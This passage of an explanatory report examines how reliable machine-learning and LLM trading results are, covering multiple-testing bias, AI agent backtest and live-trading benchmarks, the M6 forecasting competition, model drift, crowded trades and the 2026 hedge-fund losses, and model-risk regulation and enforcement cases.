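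Both views can be right, because the share of false findings depends on which ideas researchers test. Suppose genuine patterns have an average t-statistic of 3 and researchers accept anything above 2.

| | 100 ideas, half of them genuine | 1,000 ideas, 1% of them genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine ideas accepted | 42 | 8 |
| False ideas accepted | 1 | 23 |
| Share of accepted ideas that are false | 3% | 73% |

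Raising the threshold to 3.0 would lower the share in the second column to about 21% but also reject half of the genuine ideas. Published factors are probably closer to the first column, because they usually have some economic reasoning behind them and other researchers test them again. Patterns found by a computer that tries every combination of inputs are probably closer to the second. Even a pattern that replicates may not be profitable, since much of the return may come from shares that are expensive to trade.

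The right correction also depends on how an investor will use the results. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) distinguishes the false discovery rate (the share in the table's last row) from the probability of accepting even one false rule. An investor who spreads money over 50 rules can tolerate a few false ones, unlike someone who puts everything into a single rule.

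### AI agents that search for rules

AI agents can now invent a trading rule, code it, backtest it and revise it without help. *EvoQuantLab* (2026) points out that overfitting is especially severe when agents work in a loop, because each backtest influences the next idea.

*AutoAlphaBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on the Chinese stock market. In the "guided" setting, each model had 100 tasks, ten in each of ten research directions, and submitted one factor per task after about five backtests. The nine models ran roughly 4,400 backtests in this setting. In the "free" setting, the models chose their own directions. The table shows average Sharpe ratios for five of the models, on the data they used for development and on later data they couldn't see.

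| Model | Free, development | Free, later data | Guided, development | Guided, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | 2.98 | 1.84 | 2.70 | 1.77 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.56 | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.29 | 0.52 | 2.43 | 1.66 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.22 | −0.06 | 2.73 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | −0.46 | 1.51 | 0.93 |

The average ratio was lower on later data in all 26 sets of tasks for which Deng and colleagues report both figures, including a third setting in which models could read earlier proposals. Selection probably explains part of the drop, but real patterns may also have weakened. Most of the averages stayed positive, so the agents were not just fitting noise. (The later data run to September 2026, though, and the models' training text may cover part of that period.)

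Trying more versions of a factor makes the winner's backtest less trustworthy, but Deng and colleagues also found that it can produce a better winner. In a separate experiment, four models used only the development data to choose the best of several versions of each factor. All four scored higher on later data when the number of versions rose from three to ten, with Opus 5.5 improving from 21.7 to 26.4.

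### What agents do to the count

Agents increase the number of trials, but they also make the trials easier to record. Gencay's system logs every strategy automatically, so the agent can't leave out its failures. Gencay calculates that testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 would raise the threshold the best strategy must meet by about half.

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter system. An LLM proposes trading rules, and fixed code rejects near-duplicates, runs the tests and records every result in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. The final test period can be used only once per campaign. In one campaign, the LLM proposed selling a type of same-day option on a fund of Nasdaq shares on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 in the first period, 3.34 in the second and only 0.26 in the final one, and the system rejected it.

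The rejection was reasonable, but the final test was weak. It covered about six months, so if these are annual ratios, the standard error is about 1.4, and a good rule could have had a ratio of 0.26 through bad luck. Zhang also ran about two dozen campaigns, each with its own final test, and reports two findings that passed. Those campaigns count as trials too, which makes a pass by chance more likely, but one of the findings, about how much of a stock's trading takes place away from exchanges, has t-statistics between 3.1 and 5.8 in absolute value.

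Even a complete ledger doesn't show how many independent ideas an agent has tried. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaDiverse* that long research loops tend to return to a few ideas that have already worked. In the free setting of *AutoAlphaBench*, three quarters of Opus 5.5's proposals were about liquidity, or how easily a stock trades. Gencay's GPT-4.1 agent used only 22 different combinations of inputs in its 99 valid strategies. When Gencay repeated a smaller search five times, every run arrived at the same type of strategy. All five winners made money in 2022–2025, but because they are so similar, this is closer to one independent success than to five.

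*VST* (2026) acknowledges that the usual threshold is too strict when trials are correlated. Its agents produced 852 portfolios, and 47 of them beat that threshold, which is the best result expected from 852 independent portfolios with no skill. If the trials were independent, luck would rarely push more than two or three portfolios above it. But if the 47 portfolios are nearly the same, a single lucky idea could explain them all.

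A ledger also leaves out trials that other people ran. An LLM that proposes a momentum rule was probably trained on decades of research about which rules made money in the same market. The ledger records the proposal as the first trial, even though thousands of earlier backtests helped to select it.

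## Forecasts made before the outcome was known

A forecaster who records a prediction before the outcome exists can't use future information or quietly try again after seeing the result. If a researcher trains 20 networks and has to submit one by Sunday evening, Monday's result applies only to that network.

Making forecasts before the outcome is known doesn't remove the effect of luck, especially in a short test. If 20 people each submit one network, the best of the 20 benefits from luck just as the best of one researcher's 20 trials does, and a reader who hears only from the winner can't correct for it.

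### The M6 competition

The M6 competition, one of the most thorough tests of this kind, ran from March 2022 to February 2023 and offered $300,000 in prizes. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, report that 226 teams entered, 163 from the start. In 12 rounds, four weeks apart, teams submitted forecasts and investment decisions for 50 large American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. The organisers disqualified teams that had members in common or shared information privately, since one person could otherwise have made several entries.

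The teams didn't forecast prices. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on. The error score for each asset was

(1/5) × Σ (Fⱼ − Oⱼ)²,

where Fⱼ is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in group j or lower, and Oⱼ is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. A benchmark forecast of 20% for every group has an average score of 0.16. A team that gave a 100% probability to the top group would score 0 if it was right and 0.8 if the asset finished in the bottom group. If its choice was only a guess, its average score would be 0.40, so overconfidence was expensive.

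In their investment decisions, teams could buy assets or sell them short. The organisers divided each portfolio's return by its standard deviation and compared the result with the same ratio for a portfolio holding all 100 assets in equal amounts.

| Beat the benchmark in | Teams | Share of 163 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 38 | 23.3 |
| Investment | 47 | 28.8 |
| Both | 11 | 6.7 |

Of the teams, 6.7% beat both benchmarks, which is the share we would expect if the two abilities were unrelated (23.3% × 28.8% = 6.7%). Among the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the benchmark's, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.04.

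Of the 163 teams, 39 submitted once and never updated their entry, and only 26 made a new submission every time. Makridakis and colleagues found little correlation between the number of submissions and performance.

The choice of index also affects how good the teams look. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 58% of the teams lost money and that the average team lost 2.4%, while the equal-weighted benchmark gained 0.5%. Yet 69% of the teams did better than the S&P 500, which lost 4.4%. Beating that index isn't strong evidence of skill, because teams could invest as little as a quarter of their money and bet on falling prices, both of which reduce losses when the market falls.

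### Forecasting risk rather than direction

Three of the 138 teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all 12 periods. If each period had been a coin toss, the chance of at least one team doing so would have been about 3%, so some of the forecasting ability was probably real. But a team could forecast well in this contest without identifying what to buy.

Suppose a volatile asset has a 30% chance of finishing in the top group, a 30% chance of finishing in the bottom group, and equal chances of finishing in each of the other three. A team that forecasts these probabilities has an expected score of 0.182, which is better than the benchmark forecast's 0.187, but it has no reason to buy the asset or sell it short.

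The contest's overall winner, Staněk, made forecasts before the outcomes were known. *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (Staněk, 2024) describes the model, a feedforward network with two hidden layers and 81 inputs, mostly calculated from past prices. Staněk added 900 assets that weren't in the contest to get more training data. The network finished fourth in forecasting with a score of 0.157, about 2% better than the benchmark. Its advantage came entirely from predicting volatility.

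Staněk tried several ways of turning the forecasts into a portfolio, but none worked in backtests, so he chose positions to improve the team's rank. Most teams mainly bought assets, so a team that also bought would rise and fall with the others, while a team that sold short could quickly overtake them or fall further behind. Staněk bought all 100 assets in the first four periods, sold ten short in each of the next three, and sold all 100 short in the eighth. The equal-weighted benchmark happened to lose about 7% in that period, and Staněk moved up the ranking. For the rest of the contest, he bought all the assets again to protect that rank.

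This was enough for sixth place in the investment contest and first place overall. The strategy had a negative expected return. Staněk estimates that it raised the chance of a top-20 investment result from 12% to at most 19%, and attributes the final rank mostly to luck.

### Language models in live markets

Live tests are especially useful for LLMs because the models can't have memorized the outcomes. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Every day, each model read the latest prices and news and divided simulated money between cash and 15 large American stocks. Returns ranged from 1.8% to 6.3% and averaged 3.6%. Since all 21 models made money, a rising market probably explains much of the profit. The formula for updating the portfolios deducts no trading costs.

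Models that ranked higher on a popular leaderboard of general ability didn't earn more from stocks (the rank correlation was 0.05). GPT-4.1 earned the most from stocks but lost 34% over the same period in a separate test on Polymarket, where people bet on events. Yu and colleagues calculated what the agents would have earned if their decisions had taken effect several days late. Delays tended to reduce returns, so they conclude that the agents were not guessing. But the evidence for stocks is weak, because a two-day delay slightly improved the average return.

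Other researchers have built similar tests. *AI-Trader* (2025) tests six LLMs on American stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and requires them to search for most of their own information. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), the design of the agent affected live results more than the choice of LLM. *StockBench* (2025) uses a backtest, which is easier to run than a live test, and researchers keep updating it with data from after the models were trained.

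In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, six LLMs each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances on 3 November 2025. Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, while the other four had between $4,126 and $5,799. Together, the six lost 30% of their starting money.

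A week earlier, the contest had looked like a success because Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025) compared the leader's gain at that point with simulated random trading in the same assets and found that about 10% of random traders would have done as well. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do as well is about 47%.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest live record, which covers two trading systems with thousands of agents. In the first system, users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and one LLM traded for all of them for 21 days in early 2026. The median account ended with about half its starting value, and 16% made a profit. Users together withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so larger accounts probably lost a much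 smaller share. Every trade cost 2.3%, so trading an entire balance 30 times would have halved it even if prices had never moved.

In the second system, agents traded cryptocurrency futures between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Over one week in August, 15% of the active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of human traders on the same exchange, although the human sample came from a leaderboard that may have favoured successful traders. By late July, the agents had lost a total of $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The agents clearly failed, but cryptocurrencies are much more volatile than large stocks, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would do in the stock market.

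Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that a stock-trading system's simulated account gained 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the system's LLM analysts, and its largest fall from a peak was bigger than the index fund's. Jia and colleagues tested the LLM versions only by replaying past data, so the live result isn't evidence that LLMs can pick stocks.

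*Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce a well-known LLM system on five stocks over one year. In that test, trading costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

### How large a lead has to be

Whether a lead over an index is larger than luck would produce depends on how differently the two portfolios move. If both have an annual volatility of 10% and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is

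√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.9 × 10 × 10) = 4.5 percentage points a year.

Over 50 trading days, this shrinks to 4.5 × √(50/252) = 2.0 points. A trader with no skill has a 2.5% chance of leading by more than 1.96 times that amount, or 3.9 points. The threshold is higher for the best of 21 traders, because any of them could lead by luck. The table treats the traders' leads as independent.

| Length of test | Lead needed, one trader (points a year) | Lead needed, best of 21 (points a year) |
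|---|---|---|
| 50 trading days | 19.7 | 30.5 |
| 1 year | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| 5 years | 3.9 | 6.1 |

Over 50 days, the best of 21 models would need to lead the average by about 6.0 points to show that its result was probably not luck. In LiveTradeBench, GPT-4.1 led the average of the 21 models by 2.6 points. On the same assumptions, luck alone would give the best model a lead of about 3.8 points, so the ranking provides no good evidence that any model was better than the others.

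Jia and colleagues' lead of 20.1 points in less than six months is much larger, but a portfolio that follows momentum can move very differently from the index. To pass the same test, the lead would have to be about 27 points if the standard deviation of the difference between their returns was 20 points a year, or 13 points if it was 10.

LLM agents also add randomness. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A live contest that runs each model once can't distinguish a better model from a luckier run, and nobody can rerun it live on the same trading days.

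### Funds that use AI

Funds can have much longer records than these contests, but investors may see only the funds that succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 funds with no skill trail an index by an average of one percentage point a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If every fund that trails by more than five points in its first year closes, about 655 survive, and their average first-year result is 4.6 points ahead of the index. In the second year, we should expect the survivors to trail the index by an average of one point.

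Survivors can also choose how to present their results. Schneider and colleagues note that managers rarely advertise a portfolio that failed to beat its benchmark, and can make a record look better by changing the benchmark, the dates or the fees. Contests such as M6 prevent this by applying the same rules to everyone.

The choice of dates matters even for a famous investor with a complete public record. Makridakis and colleagues show that Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, beat the S&P 500 by a wide margin from 1965 to 2002, but had about the same annual gains as the index from 2003 to 2022. A long record also isn't enough if nobody has checked it. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a fund that invested with the fraudster Bernie Madoff and had a Sharpe ratio of 2.47 from 1990 to 2008.

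Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund founded in 2015, uses machine learning to predict markets and runs a tournament in which outsiders submit predictions. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that the fund's assets grew from about $540 million to more than $900 million in the year to December 2026. This 67% growth combines investment returns with money added by investors. Reaching $900 million would have taken about $306 million of new money if the fund had returned 10%, or $414 million if it had lost 10%. The article, which is based on a company announcement, gives no returns, so it is evidence of investors' confidence in Numerai rather than of the fund's performance.

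Smaller private firms can disclose even less. Knab's *No human in the loop* describes Standard Signal, a New York hedge fund in which AI handles every trade. The fund reports a Sharpe ratio above 3 and is opening to investors. That ratio would be impressive over ten years, but after only one year its standard error would be about 1. If 500 funds with no skill traded independently for a year, we would expect the best to have a ratio of about 3.

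Buczynski and colleagues noted in 2021 that there were no well-known successes among AI-run funds. This is some evidence that such funds did not often do well, because their managers would have had good reason to advertise strong results. A firm that trades only its own money would not have had that reason.

### The average forecaster and the best

Most agents in the cryptocurrency tests lost money, and fewer than a quarter of the ranked teams in M6 beat a simple benchmark. But when Makridakis and colleagues averaged the forecasts of all 138 M6 teams, the result beat the benchmark, which shows that poor forecasts can be useful when combined.

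Averaging helps because it reduces overconfidence. Suppose one team is certain an asset will finish in the top group and another is certain it will finish in the bottom group. If both are guessing, each scores 0.40 on average. Their combined forecast, 50% for each group, always scores 0.20. That is still worse than the benchmark's 0.16, but adding more teams spreads the probabilities further. Averaging helped less with investment decisions. The combined portfolio reliably beat the benchmark only after Makridakis and colleagues removed the worst 20% of teams, which nobody could have identified in advance.

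The best investment results in M6 were about as good as luck would produce. The highest annual Sharpe ratio was 2.58, while the best of 163 independent teams with no skill would be expected to reach about 2.7 after one year. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, found no evidence that the differences between teams were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.926). Simulated teams that chose their positions at random had equally extreme results.

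Skill can easily go undetected in a one-year contest, so this doesn't prove that every team lacked it. Staněk simulated a team whose expected risk-adjusted return was nearly double that of the equal-weighted portfolio. That team finished in the top ten only 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a team choosing at random.

If the leading teams had been skilled, they should have tended to stay ahead. Schneider and colleagues tested this by repeatedly picking the teams with the best recent results, as an investor choosing a fund might, and found that recent success was a poor indicator of skill.

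## Failures in use and the checks on them

A network can pass all the tests described so far and still lose money in use, because the market keeps changing after the last test.

### Drift

A trained network is a fixed function. Suppose it has learned that heavily traded shares return 0.5% over the following month. If such shares start to lose 0.5% a month, the network will still forecast a 0.5% gain, with the same apparent precision. Researchers use the term "drift" for such a change in the relationship between inputs and returns.

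*AlphaAgent* (2025) reports that in the CSI 500, an index of Chinese shares, the correlation between several standard signals and subsequent returns fell from 0.022–0.036 to almost zero over five years. The signals would still have produced a complete ranking of stocks every day, but with almost no predictive value. New signals written by an LLM kept a correlation of about 0.02, though the LLM's training text may have covered some of those years.

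Drift is hard to tell from bad luck. 李's *对冲基金创纪录抛售后，高盛建议抄底*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that after a portfolio of momentum stocks fell 10%, its median return over the next three months was 16.4%. In 2026, the portfolio rebounded from a low in March but later lost the whole gain, and after a low in July it fell another 15.4% within a month. The pattern may have broken down, but these two disappointments are weak evidence of that, because half of all past cases were by definition worse than the median.

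Drift also takes a long time to show up in an investor's own results. Suppose a trading rule has had a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0, and there is a 10% chance that it has just stopped working and its true ratio is now zero. The table shows how the investor should revise that 10% estimate if the rule then loses money.

| Rule loses money over | Chance of this if the rule still works (%) | Chance that it has stopped working (%) |
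|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 31 | 15 |
| 1 year | 16 | 26 |
| 3 years | 4 | 57 |
| 5 years | 1 | 81 |

A trading rule is probably still sound after one losing year. By the time an investor can be fairly sure that it has failed, they have lost money for several years.

### Retraining and uncertainty estimates

Retraining on recent data helps a network adapt but leaves it less data to learn from. Suppose following a signal earns an average of 1% a month, with noise of 5 percentage points, and the average suddenly changes to −1%. A model that averages the last 120 months takes more than five years to detect the change of sign, while one that averages the last 24 months takes just over a year. But if nothing has changed, the short window gives the wrong sign 16% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the long one.

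The high-frequency firms in the Dutch regulator's survey have an easier task because they can collect thousands of new observations in a day, so they lose little accuracy by retraining regularly.

Uncertainty estimates help detect some kinds of drift. If a network forecasts a monthly return of 0.5% and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the return should fall between −9.3% and 10.3% in 95% of months. If the noise doubles, only about 67% of returns fall inside that range, and the investor will soon notice. But if the true average changes from 0.5% to −0.5%, 94.5% of returns still fall inside it. Because returns are so noisy, the range is wide, and the share of returns inside it barely changes even when the average profit becomes a loss.

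Investors can also train several networks from different random starting weights and take smaller positions when the forecasts differ widely. This tends to happen when the inputs are unlike anything in the training data, such as an interest rate outside its past range. The forecasts may still be similar when they rely on a relationship that ended last month, because all the networks learned it from the same history.

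### Returns after publication

A pattern can also fade because other people trade on it. In the best-known measurement of this effect, *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 predictors from 80 published studies. For most predictors, they bought the fifth of stocks that the study favoured most and sold short the fifth it favoured least.

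| Period | Average length (months) | Average return (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 | 0.582 |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 | 0.402 |
| After publication | 156 | 0.264 |

When they compared each predictor with its own earlier returns, the decline was 26% before publication and 58% after it.

The timing helps to separate the possible causes. Returns that were pure luck should have vanished as soon as the sample ended. Publication should have made no difference if the returns were compensation for risk, because investors have no reason to trade differently when they learn of a fair reward for risk. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most the 26% to luck and overfitting, since some traders probably knew of the findings before publication. That leaves at least 32 percentage points for the effect of publication. Trading volume in the affected stocks rose after publication,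 and returns held up better where the stocks were expensive or risky to trade, which is consistent with traders removing a mispricing.

*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) supports the size of the decline, finding that returns fell by about 25% within three years of the end of the original sample, 40% within five and 50% within ten. But the effect of luck in the original sample should disappear within months, so most of this slow decline must have another cause.

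Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios by computer and kept those with a t-statistic above 2. These patterns retained about half of their returns after the sample period, the same as patterns from peer-reviewed papers. Patterns can therefore fade even if no journal has published them. Traders may have found many of these patterns through their own searches, and a pattern that a network discovers in private could fade just as quickly.

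The decline has also become steeper for newer discoveries. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) found that the loss in Sharpe ratio grew by five percentage points with each later year of publication. Publication year alone explained 30% of the variation in this loss between factors. Investors may now copy findings faster, or researchers may have to search harder and overfit more. The number of operations needed to calculate a signal also helped predict its decline, which points to overfitting.

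*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examines how much return about 200 published patterns leave for an investor who cannot trade very small companies. The table shows the median long–short return before trading costs.

| Stocks | Through 2005 (% a month) | From 2006 (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Largest, making up 90% of market value | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Even small trading costs would remove the last figure. Some patterns did much better than the median, but Chen and Welch show that luck could explain nearly all the differences. If every pattern were equally good, the variance of the t-statistics would be about 1, and it was 1.09. Their adjustment for luck cuts the best pattern's return from 0.66% to 0.06% a month. This is harsh because it shrinks every return towards zero, while a variance near 1 shows only that the patterns hardly differ from one another. Their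 average return could still be slightly positive.

Chen and Welch did not test machine-learning combinations of these patterns, which might do better. They cite evidence that portfolios combining many patterns earned 2.5% to 3.8% a month before costs through 2005, and 0% to 0.2% a month after costs since then.

Launch timing can also explain a decline. According to *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), providers tend to launch products after unusually favourable periods, so a return to ordinary conditions looks like a failure of the strategy. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns that changes in risk, trading costs and chance can produce a similar decline. *AlphaAgent* attributes the fading Chinese signals largely to crowding, but the falling correlations alone can't establish that.

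### Crowded positions and August 2007

Funds that follow the same pattern also hold similar shares, which can be more dangerous than a slow decline. Suppose a fund has $100 million of investors' money, holds $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short. If the shares it holds fall by 1% and the shares it sold short rise by 1%, it loses $8 million. To return to four dollars on each side for every dollar of investors' money, it has to sell $28 million of the shares it holds and buy back $36 million of those it sold short. Those trades move prices further in the same directions, so every fund with similar positions loses money and may have to do the same.

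This is the usual explanation for the sudden losses that many quantitative funds (which trade according to statistical models) suffered in August 2007. To reconstruct the episode, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and selling short those that had done well. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. An investor who held through all four days would have lost about 1.2%, while one who closed every position on Thursday evening would have lost about 6.7%.

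Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. They couldn't see the funds' positions, so this is an inference, but the quick rebound supports it. If bad news about the companies had pushed prices down, there would have been no reason for them to recover by Friday. This didn't require neural networks, because simple, widely known rules were enough to lead many funds into the same trades.

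### The joint losses of 2026

Hedge funds with different methods lost money together several times in 2026. Stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds each lost more than 0.8% on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to Goldman Sachs' prime brokerage, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. That had not happened on any day between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. Reuters reported these figures in *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (AsiaOne, 2026).

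It happened again a week later, on 22 October, when each group lost more than 1%, the first such day since the pandemic, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens* (2026), which summarises another Reuters report.

Shared holdings seem to have been the cause. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports that hedge funds had sold Goldman's basket of about 100 AI-related stocks for five days in a row up to 14 October, undoing net purchases built up since early 2025. On 22 October, an index of chip makers fell 6.7%, yet 337 of the S&P 500's shares rose. 李 adds that hedge funds had cut their leverage on seven of the previous eight trading days.

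The Goldman data do not show which models the funds used, so it is unclear whether they also shared models. Stock pickers, who rely on their own judgement, lost money along with the systematic funds. Technology and Asian specialists lost the most on 15 October, at 2.0% and 2.6% respectively. Investors also had good reasons to sell, including news of high American inflation and doubts about the return on AI spending. Bruno Schneller, whose firm invests in hedge funds, told Reuters that much of the industry had been trading "the same underlying theme".

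Models could still have led funds to AI shares for different reasons. The shares had risen for a long time, so a momentum model would have selected them without any information about AI. This would explain why systematic funds owned the same shares as stock pickers. Four joint losses are also a small sample, and a more volatile year should produce more of them even if the funds' positions have become no more alike.

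### Would common AI models make markets less stable?

Many investors may come to rely on the same few AI models and make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 100 funds each buy or sell shares by mistake, with a typical error of $10 million. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical combined error is $100 million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical combined error is about $710 million, which could move prices far more.

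Some evidence suggests that investors who learn from the same source start to trade alike. McLean and Pontiff found that after a predictor was published, its returns became more correlated with those of other published predictors and less correlated with those of predictors not yet published. LLM agents may also trade alike, since Gencay's repeated searches produced near-identical strategies.

However, when Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with LLMs in place of people, the LLMs copied other traders less than people had and relied more on their own information. But the LLMs could herd when told to maximise profit, and a laboratory task leaves out borrowed money and forced sales. *Return-Decay Residuals* also cites work by Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke, who examined institutional investors' holdings and found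 evidence against crowding as a general cause of the extreme losses of momentum strategies.

The risk depends on how similar the models' errors are and how much borrowed money is traded on their predictions, and the public has little data on either. The events of August 2007 show that the mechanism is real, but the losses of 2026 are not evidence that AI models have made it worse.

### False and faulty inputs

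A network that processes its inputs correctly can still give a bad forecast if an input is wrong. If a company splits each $200 share into two $100 shares and the data supplier doesn't adjust the earlier prices, the network receives a return of −50% for that day, even though shareholders lost nothing. A rule that withholds any forecast based on an extreme return would catch this error, but it would also withhold forecasts after a real crash.

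False news is harder to catch because it can look ordinary. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. American share prices fell about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Both people and programs read the post, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from automated trading.

An investor can require a second, independent source before trading on a report. Waiting gives up some of the profit from real news, since prices may move before the confirmation arrives. The check also fails if the second source only repeated the first. Capping the size of each position limits the loss from trading on false news, though it doesn't help detect it.

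### Deciding when to switch off a model

When a model loses money, someone has to decide whether it should keep trading. A manager who bought a retailer's shares because its sales were growing can check whether sales are still growing. With a network of 30,000 weights, there is no such reason to check, so the person in charge has to rely mostly on the model's recent returns, which are weak evidence until years of them have accumulated.

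Measuring each input's importance helps a little. If a network relies mainly on the past month's return, the manager can test whether that signal alone still works. But these measures describe the network's average behaviour, so they may not explain a particular forecast. LLMs do give reasons for their forecasts, but Zhu and colleagues' experiment with hidden names shows the risk of relying on them.

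Strict rules for switching off a model also cost money. A model with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 has an 82% chance of at least one losing year in ten years, so a manager who stops after any losing year will probably abandon a good model. In August 2007, stopping on Thursday meant missing Friday's recovery. But a fund that had borrowed heavily might not have survived until Friday, and its managers could not have known that prices would recover. A fund that borrows less can wait longer for evidence before it switches a model off.

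### Independent validation

Banks have had formal guidance on such problems since 2011, when American regulators issued SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators issued the same guidance, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance recommends that objective experts with enough standing to force changes challenge a model's assumptions, data and design, normally before its first use. They should also consider whether several models depend on the same data or assumptions, and examine models the bank buys from other companies. Independent reviewers are well placed to catch leakage, a missing persistence forecast or an unrealistic trading cost, because they have less reason than the developer to want a good result. They are less likely to catch drift, which may begin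 after the review, or a crowded trade, which depends on what other firms hold.

The new guidance is also weak, because regulators won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It covers conventional networks that forecast returns but excludes generative and agentic AI, such as LLM trading agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of these systems. The guidance doesn't apply to hedge funds, which run many of the strategies in this literature, because they are not banks.

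### Comparing outcomes with forecasts

The guidance also recommends that banks keep comparing forecasts with outcomes, and adjust or rebuild a model when its errors exceed a preset limit. This is the most direct check for drift, and it works faster when there are more forecasts to compare. Suppose a model ranks thousands of stocks every day, and the correlation between its ranking and the next day's returns averages 0.02, with a daily standard deviation of 0.10. If the true correlation falls to zero, the drop will equal two standard errors after about 100 trading days. For a model that forecasts one index each month, detecting drift could take decades.

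Comparing forecasts with outcomes can still mislead, because forecasts can stay accurate while profits disappear. If more funds trade on the same ranking, the shares may cost more to buy, and no measure of forecast error includes that cost. A bank therefore also has to compare expected trading costs with actual ones.

### Testing rules, limits and halts

Binding EU rules on trading algorithms took effect in 2018. Under a regulation called RTS 6, an investment firm must test an algorithm before using it or changing it substantially, and keep the tests separate from live trading. When it introduces the algorithm, it must limit such things as the number and value of its orders. The firm must also review its systems every year, which includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. It must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

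These rules target faulty orders. They would help against a failure like that of Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, when its software sent many unintended orders. But an algorithm that places orderly trades based on worthless forecasts could pass every test. The rules also apply only where a computer decides the details of an order, so they largely don't cover managers who read a network's forecast and place the order by hand.

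Position limits cap the loss from an error, whatever its cause. If a fund can put no more than 2% of its money into one company's shares, a false report that halves the price costs it at most 1%. But limits on individual companies give little protection when 50 holdings all depend on AI spending. A fund can also limit its exposure to each theme, if someone has recognised the theme beforehand. It cannot see whether its rivals are close to their own limits.

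Exchanges can also stop trading. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 during the day halts the whole market for 15 minutes, which gives people time to check a false report or a faulty program. The crowded trades described above did not trigger this halt. The index fell by only 1.2% on 22 October 2026, and its worst daily fall in August 2007 was about 3%, because funds lost money when the shares they had bought did worse than those they had sold short, not from a fall in the whole market. Separate halts apply to individual shares that move too fast, but they do little about many small moves across hundreds of shares.

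### The Two Sigma case

All these checks depend on the model in use being the one that was tested. In January 2025, the American securities regulator announced that Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment firm in New York, had settled charges that it failed to address known weaknesses in its models (SEC, 2025). According to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), many employees had unrestricted access to a database holding the parameters of some trading models, and the firm took four years to act on staff warnings. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a breach of whistleblower rules, and had already repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts.

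In September 2025, the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former model developer at Two Sigma. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Wu allegedly presented the models as original and earned millions of dollars in extra pay.

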